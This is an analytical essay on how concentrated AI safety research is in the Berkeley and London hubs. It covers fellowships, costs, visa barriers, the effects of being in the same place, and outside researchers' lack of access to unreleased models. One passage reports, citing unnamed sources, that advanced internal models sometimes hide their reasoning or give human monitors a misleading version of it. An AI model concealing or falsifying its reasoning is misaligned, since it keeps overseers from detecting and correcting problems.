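An outsider can therefore apply to several of these places without knowing anyone. Constellation encourages people to apply to its Visiting Fellowship even if they are unsure, and takes a new group every quarter. But it has said its ideal visitor already has funding, and either a mentor or enough experience to work alone. That suits a researcher with a good position in another city much better than one still trying to get a first grant. People can also refer a candidate by email, though Constellation doesn't say how much a referral helps.

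FAR.AI's grants depend more openly on introductions. FAR.AI's *Programs* says the organization can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has too few people to evaluate applications. The money comes from a $12 million grant by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so even a funder's attempt to spread its money more widely can end up relying on personal contacts. FAR.AI plans to invite public proposals.

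Lighthaven is more open, at least to those who can pay and travel. More than 600 people attended its 2025 festival for bloggers, LessOnline. In November that year, 41 writers paid to stay there and publish a post every day. They wrote about 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that month and 11 of its 20 highest-rated ones. So a few dozen people in one place can take up a good deal of a public forum's attention. The campus may not have improved their writing, since Lightcone attracted good writers to begin with.

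### How concentrated is the field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, including 604 in technical work at 67 organisations. The analysis doesn't give locations, but most of the larger organisations have a well-known head office. Seventeen clearly in the Bay Area, including Anthropic, the evaluation group METR and several university groups, account for about 255 of the 604, or 42 per cent. Five in London account for about 119, or 20 per cent.

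These shares are rough. Google DeepMind counts as London here and the training programme MATS as Bay Area, though both have people in each place. The analysis includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, which is probably too few and would make the Bay Area's share too low. On the other hand, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the analysis left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the name. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, so the same organisations and their successors might have had about 730 by September 2026. The split between cities could also have changed.

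The UK AI Security Institute, a government body in London, has about 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation in the count. London also has Google DeepMind, the evaluation company Apollo Research, Conjecture and a shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI. A researcher there can change jobs without moving to another city, though there are fewer employers to choose from than in the Bay Area. Policy work is less concentrated in the Bay Area than technical work is. The largest policy groups in the count are the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, with 40.

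Training is concentrated too. Constellation's *Programs* lists two fellowships, an incubator for new organisations and a residency for generalists. At least the fellowships and the residency take place in Berkeley.

### Training in person and online

MATS brings participants to Berkeley or London to do full-time research with a mentor. SPAR participants also have mentors, but work remotely and part-time. AI Safety Camp runs mainly online, with teams that form around proposed projects. The online programmes are easier to join for someone who has a job, a family or no American visa.

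In-person programmes can offer each participant a great deal. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* pays $8,400 a month for five months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $117,000 per fellow before housing the programme or paying its staff. A centre that spends this much on each person has to be selective, but it may still choose badly. Pace thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to pick people than inviting many MATS participants to Lightcone's office for two and a half months.

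Some programmes publish what their participants went on to do. Constellation and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, ran a one-month machine-learning course for 75 people, and over 20 per cent of them went on to full-time AI safety jobs at what Constellation calls top organisations. The figure doesn't show how many would have got such jobs without the course, and some participants may already have been about to start theirs.

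For the same reason, career rates can't show whether MATS does more for people than SPAR or AI Safety Camp. The invented numbers below show how a higher rate could mislead.

| | In-person programme | Remote programme |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 200 |
| Working in alignment two years later | 40 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Would have worked in alignment anyway | 35 | 20 |
| Careers that the programme changed | 5 (10%) | 40 (20%) |

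The in-person programme's result looks better because it chose people who were likely to succeed, but the remote one changed a larger share of its participants' careers. Real programmes also differ in whom they follow up, how long they wait and whether they count independent research on a small grant as a job. Comparing the last people a programme accepted with the first it rejected would give a much fairer estimate, if the rejected applicants answered the survey.

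### The case for Berkeley

*Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) argued for staying in the Bay Area when MIRI was considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire, although its author, who worked at MIRI, disliked living there. The author and Habryka had each worked at four organisations in this community, which would have been difficult if those organisations had been scattered. Habryka said he probably would not have relaunched LessWrong if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially. Both had moved to the Bay Area because of MIRI and a related organisation. If he is right, the field's main public forum came out of a friendship between people who lived in the same place.

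Researchers who came later describe similar benefits. Alex Mallen, now at Redwood Research, says on Constellation's website that without its fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved there long-term or got his job, at least not within the following year. Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind says he heard ideas at Constellation that later became highly influential. Constellation chose these quotations to promote its programmes, and the page doesn't include people who came and gained nothing. Still, both men describe specific benefits that would be hard to get from a forum.

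The measured evidence comes from outside these offices. Laboratories in Paris collaborated more after moving into the same building, and AI researchers who are near each other are more likely to write papers together. Pace, however, thought Lightcone's office had produced few new projects except between people who already had a long history. But he was writing after about 17 months, and the extra papers in Paris took at least two years to appear, so the office may have closed too soon for him to see the benefit.

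A 2023 Open Philanthropy survey comes closest to measuring what helped people in the field. Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people who it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and similar risks to choose up to four influences that had been most important to them. About 125 named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 90 named university groups and 70 named conferences on effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the field. About 40 named LessWrong, not counting the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 15 named Lightcone's other work, which included its Bay Area office.

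Comparing the forum with the office is unfair because far more people can read a website than work in an office, and the office was open for only part of the period. The survey also left out people who had tried and failed to enter the field. But university groups and conferences did well, and they let people meet in many cities, so meeting in person may be very useful without requiring a permanent move to Berkeley.

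### The case against it

Lightcone's office cost about $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors, plus roughly $75,000 a year in staff time. That is about $1,160 a month for each of the hundred or so people with regular access, though Habryka thought the rent was 50% higher than it needed to be. A researcher who moves to Berkeley without a funded place also has to pay for housing.

Some researchers can't move to the Bay Area even with funding, because they can't get a visa. Constellation advises foreign visitors on visa applications, but it requires fellows to come in about three days a week and offers no remote places. *Location Discussion Takeaways* recommended supporting smaller centres such as Prague. Researchers from elsewhere in the European Union can move there far more easily than to the United States. It also raised the concern that Berkeley's success had drained talent from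 local groups in other cities.

Being in Berkeley doesn't guarantee access to the people there. One visitor who had urged others to spend a summer in the area wrote a year later that much of the benefit had depended on being outgoing and having access to a good office, and that many people got substantially less from the trip. Habryka, who ran one of those offices, wrote that he too had worried about missing an important inner circle. A community organiser found Boston more relaxed, but expected the same status ranking to appear there if it became as popular. Status may therefore be a problem in any successful hub, wherever it is.

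People who see one another every day may also come to share mistakes. Many alignment researchers told Habryka that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or keeping some distance from its social scene, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. Pace complained that people framed too many discussions as a choice between the views of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another early alignment researcher, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had far more money and staff than either and had barely explained his views. These accounts come from two people who were unhappy with their community, and no one has measured whether Berkeley's researchers agree with one another more than those elsewhere. But the accounts fit the evidence from Paris, where neighbouring laboratories came to cite the same literature.

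Private contacts can also affect the public forum. Habryka wrote that several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or comments, or to threaten their authors with moderation. One topic was whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. Habryka thought the posts were harmless, and none of these people had first argued their case in the comments. An ordinary reader wouldn't have known about the requests.

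### Models that only employees can use

An office can give a visitor a desk and introductions, but not access to a company's unreleased model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) writes that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of these models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

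Companies don't always intend to release such models. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release one called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also said it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. This evidence comes from the company itself, whereas most of Mills's account comes from unnamed sources.

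The strongest models matter to alignment research partly because they may misbehave in new ways. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. An employee can test such a model, compare versions from different stages of training and read the company's records of incidents. An outsider may not know to look for this behaviour, and if only the stronger models show it, she may not be able to reproduce it in a public one.

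The gap could widen, because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would leave outside researchers studying older or weaker systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If that is true, outsiders could be unable to study the models that most need their scrutiny.

Access to a company's unreleased models is more like a university's old advantage of having an expensive laser than the advantage of being on a mailing list. Better communication can't give outsiders that access unless the company also agrees to share. Researchers can work with these companies without holding a permanent job there. Some outside organisations test models before release, and OpenAI runs a fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 that provides a stipend, computing and mentors. Fellows may work at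 Constellation or remotely, according to AI Safety Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The fellowship description mentions credits for using OpenAI's models, but not access to unreleased ones.

### Two newcomers

Suppose Hanna and Jorge are equally able, have similar degrees and study the same public model. Hanna has a six-month fellowship at Constellation, and Jorge works from Lima.

| Question | What the evidence documents | What is a guess |
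|---|---|---|
| Who can read new work? | Both can read public posts and preprints, but some drafts stay private | Hanna sees more drafts and hears about results earlier |
| Who can join the discussion? | Both face the same forum rules, but only Hanna can join the office's daily lunches | Established researchers answer her more often |
| Who finds collaborators? | In AI as a whole, nearby researchers write more papers together | Hanna finds a co-author sooner |
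| Whose work do others cite? | Nothing specific to alignment; in political science, people with more informal contacts have more citations | Researchers who have met Hanna cite her more |
| Who sets the agenda? | FAR.AI funds only nominated researchers, and companies control access to their best models | Hanna is more likely to get a nomination or a job |

Most of what people say about Berkeley is guesswork. The guesses are plausible, and several have support from other fields, but nobody has tracked equally able alignment researchers who do and don't work in its offices. Comparing Constellation's fellows with everyone else wouldn't show whether the offices help, because Constellation tends to choose people who already have funding and experience.

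Jorge's disadvantage also depends on what he works on. If he has a theorem that a reader can check in an afternoon, he may need only one good reader, whom he could find on a forum. If he needs to learn which experiments fail and why, missing the conversations Hanna hears at lunch will hurt him more. Collins's laser builders similarly needed to talk to someone who had built a laser. Jorge could make up part of the difference with a remote mentor or a few short visits.

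Hanna's Bay Area office gives her less of an advantage in learning about unreleased models than one might expect. Constellation's *Network & Research* advertises weekly talks and events that bring specialists together, so she may well sit next to someone who used such a model that morning. But unless the company lets that person talk about it, she will learn little more about the model than Jorge does.
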